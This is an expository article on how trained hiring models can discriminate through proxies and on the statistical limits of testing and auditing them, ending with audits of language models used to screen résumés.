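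Finally, the employer sets a pass mark. If it is 0.25, everyone who mentions softball fails, that is, 20 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men. The impact ratio is 80 ÷ 95, or 0.84, so the model still satisfies the four-fifths rule.

No step in this procedure refers to discrimination. The loss measures how far the model's scores are from past decisions, so a model that copied the recruiters' preference for men would have a lower loss than one that treated everybody alike. An engineer can try to prevent this by changing the examples, the labels, the inputs, the loss or the pass mark, but has to decide to do so and know what to change.

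Better labels, such as job performance, would help most in this example, but the employer has them only for people it hired. Researchers have the same difficulty. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) describes a model that predicts hiring managers' decisions from résumés, but the researchers could evaluate it only on shortlisted applicants. Its AUC of 0.68 means that it ranks a randomly chosen successful applicant above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 68 per cent of the time. It predicted equally well for men and women, but the managers' decisions could be equally predictable for both and still be biased. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) examines a related problem. Only applicants whom recruiters choose to interview can have a hiring outcome to learn from. The researchers trained a model on applicants interviewed by lenient recruiters and applied it to those interviewed by strict ones,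 to check whether the two groups of recruiters were selecting on things missing from the data.

Changing the loss is more direct. The average man in the example scores about 0.01 more than the average woman, and an engineer who knows the applicants' sex can add a penalty for that difference:

new loss = old loss + λ × (men's average score − women's average score)²

The engineer chooses λ, the price of a disparity. At λ = 10 the weight on softball shrinks from −0.069 to −0.022, and at λ = 100 it shrinks to −0.003. It never quite reaches zero, because the training procedure is still trading the disparity against agreement with the old decisions. A penalty like this turns a requirement into a preference. (Some training methods impose a property exactly, for properties that someone can state in a suitable form.)

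### How a proxy restores a deleted characteristic

The softball model penalises softball because it is not given applicants' sex, and playing softball is evidence that an applicant is a woman. If sex were an input, the best fit would score men 0.40 and women 0.20 and give softball a weight of zero, since applicants who play it did no worse than others of the same sex.

Since the recruiters' decisions depended on sex and nothing else in the résumé, the best possible prediction is

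score = 0.40 − 0.20 × P(woman | résumé)

where P(woman | résumé) is the share of women among applicants with the same inputs. Of the 125 applicants who mention softball, 100 are women, so P is 0.8 and the score is 0.24.

One hobby restores only part of the deleted information, but a résumé contains many such clues. Suppose the model also uses two other terms, each found on 20 per cent of women's résumés and 5 per cent of men's, and that all three terms occur independently within each sex. Each term on a résumé quadruples the odds that the applicant is a woman. With two terms, the odds are 16 to 1 and the predicted score is 0.21. With three, the odds are 64 to 1 and the score is 0.20, the rate at which the recruiters hired women. The few men who list all three terms get the same low score.

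Kästner gives an example of a check that would miss this. For a credit-rating model *f*, an engineer might require that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(swap_gender(*x*)) for every applicant *x*

The softball model satisfies the equivalent requirement for every possible résumé because it has no input for sex. Kästner calls this a simple and possibly naive property, since other inputs correlate with gender. Deleting those inputs too would remove useful information if they are also relevant to the job, as employment gaps may be.

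### Why the parts cannot be checked separately

Programmers could write the hiring rule about Java, experience and gaps as three functions, one for each condition. Each function would have its own specification, and a tester who found that the program miscounted gaps would know which function to repair. Kästner points out that engineers can divide work like this only if they can say what each part is supposed to do.

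The parts of a trained model are its weights, and nobody can say what any particular weight should be. Suppose past applicants listed either both a career break and a "returner programme", a scheme that helps people back into work, or neither. The employer hired the first group less often, so the best fit takes seven points off their scores. The two weights must therefore add up to minus seven, but the records don't determine how to divide that total between them.

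| | Weight of "career break" | Weight of "returner programme" | Effect of listing both | Effect of listing only the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −7 | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| Model B | 0 | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Model C | −20 | +13 | −7 | −20 |

Suppose the employer requires that a career break must not lower anyone's score. An auditor who checked only the weight of "career break" would approve model B, even though B deducts seven points from every past applicant who had a break. The requirement is about the combined effect of the weights, so the auditor has to examine them together. This is possible with two weights, but a neural network passes its inputs through layers of intermediate sums, and most of its weights don't correspond to any particular word. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, say that such models unavoidably lack a design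 specification because engineers cannot set so many parameters by hand.

Kästner suggests calling the trained model the specification. Engineers could then check the program that runs the model, but this would only confirm that the program subtracts the seven points correctly.

Kästner notes that ordinary software rarely has a complete, formal specification either, and that engineers make do with vague descriptions, conversation and a lot of testing. But someone worried about the gap function in a written program can write the missing specification for that function and check the code against it.

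### Models that differ only by chance

Models A, B and C would get identical results on any test that used applicants like those in the records. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found much the same thing with full-sized models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Engineers usually hold back a random sample of their examples, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-out ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on this held-out test. Which model it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the model's starting weights.

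This is a different problem from biased records. Penalising softball improves a model's fit to the biased records, so any model that fits them well will do it. Models A, B and C, however, fit the records equally well, and would still do so if every past decision had been fair. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the effect of misleading data with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict the diagnosis in that data, so retraining with a new seed would not have removed the reliance on them.

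In their main experiments, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only small details such as the random seed. One experiment used 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Even on the ordinary pictures, two copies gave different answers about 16 per cent of the time on average.

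Another experiment is closer to hiring because it concerned gender and occupations. The researchers trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times with different random seeds. They then adapted each version 20 times to each of two tasks, producing 100 models per task.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. The researchers then measured how much closer each model placed "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They repeated this for other occupations and compared the results with the percentage of workers in each occupation who are women. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. The other task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per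 cent, but the correlation with the percentage of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

The models' accuracy was only weakly related to how much they relied on gender. The rank correlation was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. This suggests that a model can be accurate without strong gender associations, but an engineer who picks the most accurate model has no particular reason to expect it to lack them.

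These results are from 2020, the models are old, and none of them scored job applicants. Some of the evidence is also weak. When the researchers trained ten classifiers of skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation looked like more than chance for only one type (*p* = 0.03), and they called the finding exploratory. A larger image classifier varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures, but its standard deviation there was still 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 on the standard test. It seems that a held-out test can leave important behaviour undetermined, but an employer would have to measure how much it does so for a particular hiring model.

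### Equal accuracy, different applicants rejected

Researchers later used the term predictive multiplicity for cases where equally accurate models give different answers about the same person. Two models that are each right about 900 of 1,000 applicants may agree about everyone, or may disagree about as many as 200 if they make mistakes about different people. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) lists the lack of a justification for a rejection among the risks. A rejected applicant can reasonably ask why the employer used that model when an equally accurate one would have passed them.

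Multiplicity can also help applicants. US law lets a claimant win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative, and multiplicity suggests that one will often exist that is no less accurate. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) makes this connection but adds that developers have limited labelled data, so they cannot observe every point on which the candidate models disagree.

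An arbitrary rejection does more harm if other employers repeat it. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity* reports an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that one employer's arbitrary criteria do little damage, since applicants can try elsewhere, but that if every company uses the same system, some people cannot get hired anywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides some evidence for this. When one provider's models assessed every applicant, more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than a statistical baseline predicted. The number was close to the baseline when no single procedure did the screening. The comparison is rough because the data for this second case rarely contained the same résumé twice, so the researchers treated résumés as one applicant's if they matched on characteristics such as first name, race and gender.

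It is less clear what happens when a recruiter makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) observes that research on multiplicity has generally not tested whether disagreements between models change what people decide after seeing the scores. A recruiter might ignore an arbitrary score or trust it.

### What could serve as the requirement

If training doesn't start from a specification, engineers need something else to judge the result by. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) draws on interviews with four data scientists and concludes that moving from coding to training changes how people have to handle requirements. Researchers disagree about what has to change.

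Kästner would give up the idea of a correct model. A function that calculates tomorrow's date has a bug if it is wrong about a single day, but nobody rejects a cancer-detection model over a single wrong diagnosis. Such a model might be pretty good at 90 per cent accuracy, and Kästner would judge it by whether it fits its purpose well enough to be useful. He quotes the statistician George Box, who said that all models are wrong but some are useful, and who also advised scientists to worry about important errors rather than minor ones. On this view, evaluating a model is validation, not verification, because there is no specification to verify it against.

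This describes well how engineers evaluate predictions, and it allows for mistakes, but it works less well for discrimination. An employer can tolerate some wrong predictions about a developer's future performance, but rejecting her because she is a woman may break the law even if the model is right about 99 per cent of applicants. A model can also fit the employer's purpose and still treat some applicants badly, so somebody has to decide whose purpose counts. Kästner's partial answer is to measure accuracy separately for different groups and to test particular behaviours. He also recommends rules such as the gender swap, which he calls partial specifications, so he accepts that engineers can state some of what they want exactly, even if they cannot state all of it.

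Kuwajima and colleagues, then all at the car-parts maker DENSO, want to keep requirements and propose using test data as one. Engineers now usually collect what data they can and split it at random into training and test sets. Kuwajima and colleagues would have the developer and the customer first agree on what the test set must contain and how well the model must do on each part of it. Their example is a car that has to tell pedestrians from vehicles. In the specification, 40 per cent of the test images show fine days, 30 per cent fine nights, 20 per cent rainy days and 10 per cent rainy nights, and each condition has its own targets. On fine days, when many pedestrians are about, the model should recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians and 80 per cent of vehicles. The training data then serves as the design, which engineers revise until the model meets the targets.

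An employer could do something similar by specifying how many qualified women over 50 the test set must contain and what share of them must pass. This would force the employer to decide in advance which groups matter, and it would give the vendor a definite target. But while people can agree whether a picture shows a pedestrian, whether a past applicant was qualified is a judgement. If the label comes from a biased recruiter, a model can meet the specification by reproducing the recruiter's bias.

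Kuwajima and colleagues acknowledge that the number of conditions also grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and two disability statuses make 80 groups. Amazon built 500 models for different jobs and locations, which would make 40,000 combinations, and testing 100 qualified applicants in each would mean finding four million people. Kuwajima and colleagues also accept that test data cannot measure some properties, such as whether tiny changes to an input alter the answer, and that conditions in use drift away from those in the test. More fundamentally, a test set is a list of examples, so a model can meet every target and still do anything with an applicant who is not on the list.

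A rule can cover applicants who are not on any list. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues argue in *Machine Learning with Requirements* that engineers often know some rules before they collect any data and should write them down in formal logic, even though the rules don't describe the whole task. Their evidence comes from driving and medicine. One set of driving videos has 243 rules about which of 41 labels can go together, for instance that a traffic light cannot be both red and green. Researchers trained six models on the videos, and at every confidence threshold they used, at least 89 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule. Some of the training data broke the rules too.

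The medical example uses a single rule, that a patient's risk of developing diabetes within six years cannot be lower than the risk within five. The researchers trained models on patient records from UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict the risk over each period from one to ten years. Two kinds of model broke the rule at least once for about 20 per cent of patients, and two others, including neural networks, did so for over 99 per cent. The least accurate kind had the fewest violations.

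These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because with 243 rules a prediction has many chances to break one, and the diabetes models predicted each period separately, with nothing to make their answers consistent. But this supports the argument, because it shows that a model can be accurate without following a rule that nobody built in. Giunchiglia and colleagues therefore want requirements to be set first and used to shape the data, model, training and tests, with engineers revising any that turn out to be wrong.

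One of the paper's referees asked how engineers would model the requirements, and what was new about the proposal when fairness and robustness were already considered alongside accuracy. Giunchiglia and colleagues replied that the proposal was new partly because it stated requirements formally, so that software could build them into a model automatically. They also concede that how to define and use such knowledge is still largely an open question.

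An employer could require that more relevant experience never lowers an applicant's score, or that replacing "she" with "he" never changes it. These rules would catch real faults and, unlike a test set, they apply to every applicant. But people dispute nearly every formula for non-discrimination, unlike the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Many of those formulas also compare groups of applicants, and rules that relate several cases need a more expressive logic. Giunchiglia and colleagues say that models can already be trained with such rules but cannot be guaranteed to satisfy them.

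*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a conference paper, says that the field still needs a systematic process for modelling requirements for machine learning. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues suggest drawing a diagram of what causes what and deriving the requirements for the data and the model from it. They tried this on an industrial fault detector, where engineers know a good deal about the causes. In hiring, the diagram might show that having children leads to career breaks and that breaks lead to lower scores, but someone would still have to decide whether an employer may count a career break against an applicant.

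## What a finite number of tests can show

Some requirements are exact enough to test, for example that replacing "she" with "he" on an application never changes its score. A tester can check this on some applications but not all, because a résumé model has too many possible inputs. Even if a model registered only whether each of 60 terms was present, a computer scoring a million inputs a second would need about 36,500 years to score every possible input. Amazon's models looked for 50,000 terms.

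Engineers who test other products can often assume that similar conditions give similar results, so a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry 20. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this assumption isn't safe for software, which fails on particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee rather than under excessive load. Many fitted models are smoother than that, and a small change to a résumé usually changes the score only slightly, but even a slight change can move an applicant across the pass mark. Testers therefore have to rely on a sample.

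### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws applications at random from those the model will face and makes a copy of each with the pronouns changed. A test fails if the two versions get different results. Let *p* be the unknown share of applications that would fail. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is large, a clean run is unlikely. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

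(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and use it when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in medical journals to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For 10 clean tests, it gives a bound of 30 per cent, but the exact figure is 26. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a more general formula for other levels of confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

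With 10,000 clean tests, the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so an employer that receives a million applications could still have 300 failures. It may well have none, but a model with 300 failures per million would pass all 10,000 tests about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean tests, and no number of tests lowers it to zero.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the tester makes the 10,000 pairs from only 200 résumés, by putting 50 pairs of names on each, the pairs from one résumé will tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case the tester has only 200 independent results, and the bound is 1.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the applicants the model will assess, so the bound may not hold for next year's applicants if they are different.

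A tester can sometimes learn more by testing nearly everyone. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99 per cent of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare. Similarly, an employer could run the pronoun test on every application it received last year and know exactly how many failed, though only for that year.

If the model fails a test, the employer will want to repair it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time without failure. The problem is worse for a fitted model because retraining can change all its weights, so the tests it passed before the repair were tests of a model the employer no longer uses.

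Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving the rarer ones for later. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The penalty Amazon found for the word "women's" was probably a fault that showed up often, and many weaker proxies for gender would be harder to find.

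### The same limit in aircraft software

People who build safety-critical software met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) use the same formula for the probability of at least one failure in *n* inputs, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. They consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

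Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a clean test. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, it must first have run for a billion. By the same calculation, a hiring model that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting through a million applications without one.

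An observer with good reason to expect a perfect model could be much more confident. If an engineer knows that a model ignores pronouns altogether, the pronoun test will never fail, and there is little point in running it. But that knowledge comes from examining the model. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if testers can run a system for only 1,000 hours and need an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failure, they essentially have to believe it has that chance before they start testing.

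Hiring models have an advantage over aircraft because they can be tested much faster than they receive applications. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems like this. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that handles a single input a month needs 16 days. A hiring model that receives a million applications a year gets one about every 32 seconds, and a computer might test 1,000 pairs a second. At that rate, testing three million pairs would take 50 minutes.

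Computing time therefore does not limit the testing of a hiring model. Butler and Finelli add that testers must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini said in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the testing equipment and the means of judging the answers had become more important. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

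### Judging a single rejection

In software engineering, an oracle is whatever tells a tester the right answer, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University's course Machine Learning in Production, uses the example of a function that returns the next day's date. A tester can easily generate random dates and check the function's answers against a calendar. Random medical images for a cancer model are also easy to generate, but somebody still has to find out which of them show cancer.

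The slides list several ways around the problem, but most of them fail for hiring. People can work out the right answers by hand, but for a hiring model those people would be recruiters, whose own judgement may worry the employer. Testers can compare a program with one they know is correct, but nobody has a correct hiring model. They can also check that the program never crashes, but that doesn't show whether it discriminates.

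There may be no record that shows whether a model discriminated against a particular applicant. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply with equally good qualifications, and 80 men and 60 women pass. If women had passed at the same rate as men, 20 of the 40 rejected women would have passed. This is a strong reason to suspect discrimination, but the figures don't show which 20 women would have passed. Any of the 40 can cite the disparity, and the employer can reply that 20 equally qualified men were also rejected.

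An unreliable judge also weakens the bound given by the rule of three. If a panel reviews 10,000 randomly chosen decisions and recognises only half of the discriminatory ones, a clean review gives a bound of 6 in 10,000 instead of 3. If it recognises one in ten, the bound is 30 in 10,000. A panel that wrongly condemns one fair decision in 1,000 will report about ten cases of discrimination even if the model never discriminates. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to a clean audit, and the auditor may have no way to measure what share of discriminatory decisions the panel recognises.

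### What a paired test shows

A paired test compares the model's answers to two applications that are alike except for a signal of a protected characteristic, such as a pronoun or a name. The tester doesn't need an oracle, because the test doesn't depend on knowing whether the applicant deserves to pass. If one copy passes and the other fails, the signal made the difference, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same application.

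Paired testing is older than hiring models. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* cites an influential experiment that switched white-sounding and African American-sounding names on otherwise identical résumés and found significant bias among human recruiters. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) reports that French courts have accepted paired tests as evidence since 2006.

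One failed pair refutes the claim that the signal never matters. A passed pair is much weaker evidence about discrimination, because the model may use a different signal from the one the tester changed. The softball model, for example, would pass every pronoun test and still reject women more often than men.

Besse and colleagues showed this with data on about 48,000 people from a 1994 US census. Their models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, as a stand-in for a loan decision. In the data, women were 36 per cent as likely as men to earn that much. Removing sex from the inputs left the models' impact ratios almost unchanged, because other inputs carried the same information.

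They then built a model that no paired test on sex could catch. It predicts an outcome for each person twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and returns the better of the two:

new result(*x*) = better of *f*(*x*, man) and *f*(*x*, woman)

Changing the applicant's sex doesn't change the result, so every pair passes. This also had little effect on the impact ratio. A vendor could use the trick to pass an audit, but a vendor that deletes the applicant's sex gets much the same result without intending to deceive anyone.

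A tester can try to catch proxies by changing more of the application. If the man's copy mentions baseball where the woman's mentions softball, the softball model fails the test. Few people would object to changing the sport. But if the tester also removes a fourteen-month career break from the man's copy, the employer can say the two applicants no longer have the same experience. Besse and colleagues suggest comparing each person with the closest person of the other sex, and letting the characteristics that depend on sex vary too. Somebody has to decide which characteristics those are, as with counterfactual fairness.

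### How many applicants an impact ratio needs

Comparing selection rates catches proxies that paired tests miss, because it counts how many men and women pass, whatever the reason. But it requires real applicants, often a great many of them.

Suppose a model's true selection rates are 20 per cent for men and 17 per cent for women, an impact ratio of 0.85. An auditor sees only a sample and wants 95 per cent confidence that the true ratio is above 0.80. With *n* applicants in each group, the logarithm of the observed ratio has a standard error of about

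√[(0.80/0.20 + 0.83/0.17) ÷ *n*] = √(8.88 ÷ *n*)

The standard error measures how much the result would vary from one sample to another. For a one-sided bound at 95 per cent, the auditor subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the observed value. If the observed ratio is exactly 0.85, the bound reaches 0.80 when

1.645 × √(8.88 ÷ *n*) = ln(0.85 ÷ 0.80) = 0.0606

which gives an *n* of about 6,500, or 13,000 applicants in all. Besse and colleagues give a formula that works with the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, and it gives about 6,950 per group.

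Even with 6,500 per group, the auditor has only about a 50 per cent chance of success. The observed ratio will be below 0.85 about half the time, which will put the bound below 0.80 even though the model meets the standard. For an 80 per cent chance, the auditor needs about 15,000 per group.

A smaller group needs fewer members, because the comparison group is much larger and adds almost no uncertainty. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the pool, about 3,600 members are enough for an even chance, but finding them takes about 360,000 applicants.

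The table repeats the calculation for other true ratios, with the larger group's selection rate at 20 per cent throughout.

| True impact ratio | Per group, for an even chance | Per group, for an 80% chance | Whole pool if the group is 1% of it, for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 430 | 990 | 22,000 |
| 0.90 | 1,700 | 3,800 | 90,000 |
| 0.85 | 6,500 | 15,000 | 360,000 |
| 0.81 | 160,000 | 370,000 | 9.1 million |

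An employer whose model treats two large groups alike can show this with a moderate number of applicants. The number needed becomes impractical when the true ratio is close to the threshold or the group is small. In a real example from German credit decisions, Besse and colleagues found a ratio of 0.77 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data could not establish whether the true ratio was above or below 0.80. They complain that most work using the ratio reports it without an interval.

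An employer with too few applicants for a useful test could combine data from several jobs or several years. But combining jobs can reverse a comparison between groups, as combining departments did in the Berkeley admissions data, and the model may have changed between years.

### Combined groups and repeated comparisons

A model can discriminate against people with a certain combination of characteristics even when the averages for each characteristic show no disparity, as in the earlier example of a model that passes only white men and Black women. In 2018 Michael Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering. They proposed checking a very large number of subgroups, but proved that finding the worst-treated one is computationally hard in general, even when the subgroups are defined fairly simply.

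Two sexes, seven ethnic categories, two age bands and two disability statuses make 2 × 7 × 2 × 2 = 56 groups. Some of these will be tiny. If half the applicants are women, 20 per cent are over 40, 10 per cent are disabled and 1 per cent belong to a particular ethnic category, and these characteristics are unrelated, then one applicant in 10,000 is a disabled woman over 40 from that category. Finding 3,600 such women would take 36 million applicants.

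Brookings recommends that auditors examine such overlaps and divide broad categories, for instance by separating Middle Eastern applicants from white ones. This is sensible, but each division makes the samples smaller.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose an auditor compares the largest group with each of the other 55 and reports any shortfall that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. A model that treats all 56 groups alike would set off about three false alarms on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 94 per cent.

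The standard way to limit false alarms across 55 comparisons is to divide the 5 per cent significance threshold by 55, but this makes an auditor more likely to miss real disparities. An auditor needs about 1,150 applicants per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a selection rate of 16 per cent against one of 20 when making a single comparison, and about 2,900 when making 55.

An employer that wants to show that every group has a ratio above 0.80 has the opposite difficulty. Suppose every true ratio is 0.85 and each group has 15,000 applicants, so that each comparison has an 80 per cent chance of success. All 55 would succeed together in only about one audit in 200,000. An 80 per cent chance of succeeding with all of them takes about 45,000 applicants per group. (These figures also treat the comparisons as independent. In practice they share a comparison group, which improves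 the odds somewhat.)

A vendor may fit a separate model for each client and job, and Brookings estimates that some vendors produce hundreds or thousands a year, probably too many to audit individually. In one audit Brookings describes, researchers from Northeastern University examined seven Pymetrics models, some of them chosen at random. If all seven had been chosen at random and had passed, the exact version of the rule of three would still put the upper limit on the share of the vendor's models that would fail at 35 per cent. The researchers also examined the source code, which gave them better grounds for a general conclusion than the seven results alone.

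### Choosing tests instead of sampling them

An experienced tester may object that nobody tests software by picking inputs at random. The Carnegie Mellon slides recommend testing the date function on leap years and the last days of months, because errors often occur at such boundaries. For models, they recommend separate test sets for important cases, difficult cases and different groups of people. Brookings suggests testing with invented applicants unlike those in the training data, because a model may handle such applicants badly and many of them may have disabilities.

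The objection is right about finding faults, because targeted tests can find a fault that random tests miss. Suppose 2 per cent of applicants have had a career break, and a model fails the pronoun test for 1 per cent of them and for nobody else. The overall failure rate is 2 in 10,000, so 10,000 random tests have a 14 per cent chance of finding no failures. A tester who suspects career breaks and runs 500 tests on those applicants has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

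Software can help testers choose which cases to check. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes HyFair, a program that looks for people whose predicted outcome changes when only their protected characteristics change. A mathematical solver finds starting cases, and a guided random search explores the cases near them. In a test on a neural network that predicts income and has 90 combinations of protected characteristics, the solver found 18.6 starting cases on average, compared with 0.6 for an earlier tool. The worst cases were people who could get 19 distinct levels of score depending only on their protected characteristics. On average, 3.8 of the 2,245 discriminatory cases were that bad, so a tester who looked at a few dozen at random would probably have seen none.

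But a clean result from chosen tests is harder to interpret than one from a random sample. The 500 tests on applicants with career breaks would miss a fault concerning applicants who had served in the army. The rule of three does not apply to HyFair's search either, because it deliberately looks for unusual cases instead of sampling applicants at random. A tester can check the date function on one ordinary day in March and reasonably assume that it works on the others, because the same calendar rules apply to all of them, but nobody has a comparable reason to assume that a fitted model treats all applicants with career breaks alike.

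A tester can combine the two approaches by choosing the groups and then sampling at random within each. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also works within subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. If 500 tests in each of the 56 groups are all clean, each group has a bound of 0.6 per cent. The same 28,000 tests spread at random over the whole pool would give an overall bound of about 1 in 10,000. But disabled women over 40 from the smallest ethnic category are only one applicant in 10,000, so probably only about three of the tests would involve them. If the employer has never had 500 applicants from that group, the tester will have to invent some, and the bound will then apply to applicants like the invented ones.

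## Why a passed test may not hold in use

Anyone who relies on a test result assumes that later applications will resemble the tested ones and that the system will stay the same. Besides the model, the system includes the instructions the employer gives it, the pass mark and the recruiter who reads the scores. These all help decide who gets an interview, and any of them can change after the test.

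Language models make it easy to change a hiring system after it has been tested. They are general-purpose programs trained on huge amounts of text, and an employer can use one to screen résumés without first training it on hiring records. The employer writes a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary words, adds the résumé and asks for a score or a yes or no. Anyone who edits the prompt changes the system, and may not think to test it again.

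### What audits of language models have found

Researchers have run many paired tests on language models, usually by changing the name on a résumé. Their results differ on which applicants the models favour.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They put names associated with Black or White men or women on 554 résumés, compared these with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10 per cent of résumés closest to each description. White names did significantly better in 85.1 per cent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names did better in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. White men did better than Black men in every test. These percentages do not show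 how large the gap was in any test, and with more than three million comparisons even a small gap can be statistically significant.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found gaps in the other direction. The researchers took the applications of 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight chat models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, rated the versions from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

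A larger audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), found racial gaps in both directions. It gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job advertisements and asked for a yes or no. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. In a field experiment with large US employers, the gap had been 1.6 points. The other 13 models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

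These are average gaps, and a name can change many decisions without affecting the average much. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Every newer model did so in at least 547 pairs, more than 2 per cent of the total. Some of these differences may be random, because a language model can give different answers to the same question even at its most predictable setting.

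In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. For hiring, they put 40 names on each of 12 invented profiles. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups across the three fields remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the models had to say yes or no to a job applicant, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

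Vohra and Ravikiran warn against reading their result as a certificate of fairness, though an employer could easily take it as evidence that current models are safe to use. One reason for caution is that the study used minimal prompts.

### Realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether telling a model not to discriminate still works when the prompt looks more like an employer's. The researchers took 111 résumés of IT workers, gave each a name and pronouns that signalled race and sex, and asked eight models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, which ranged from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs about equal opportunity.

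With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions and added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumés. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

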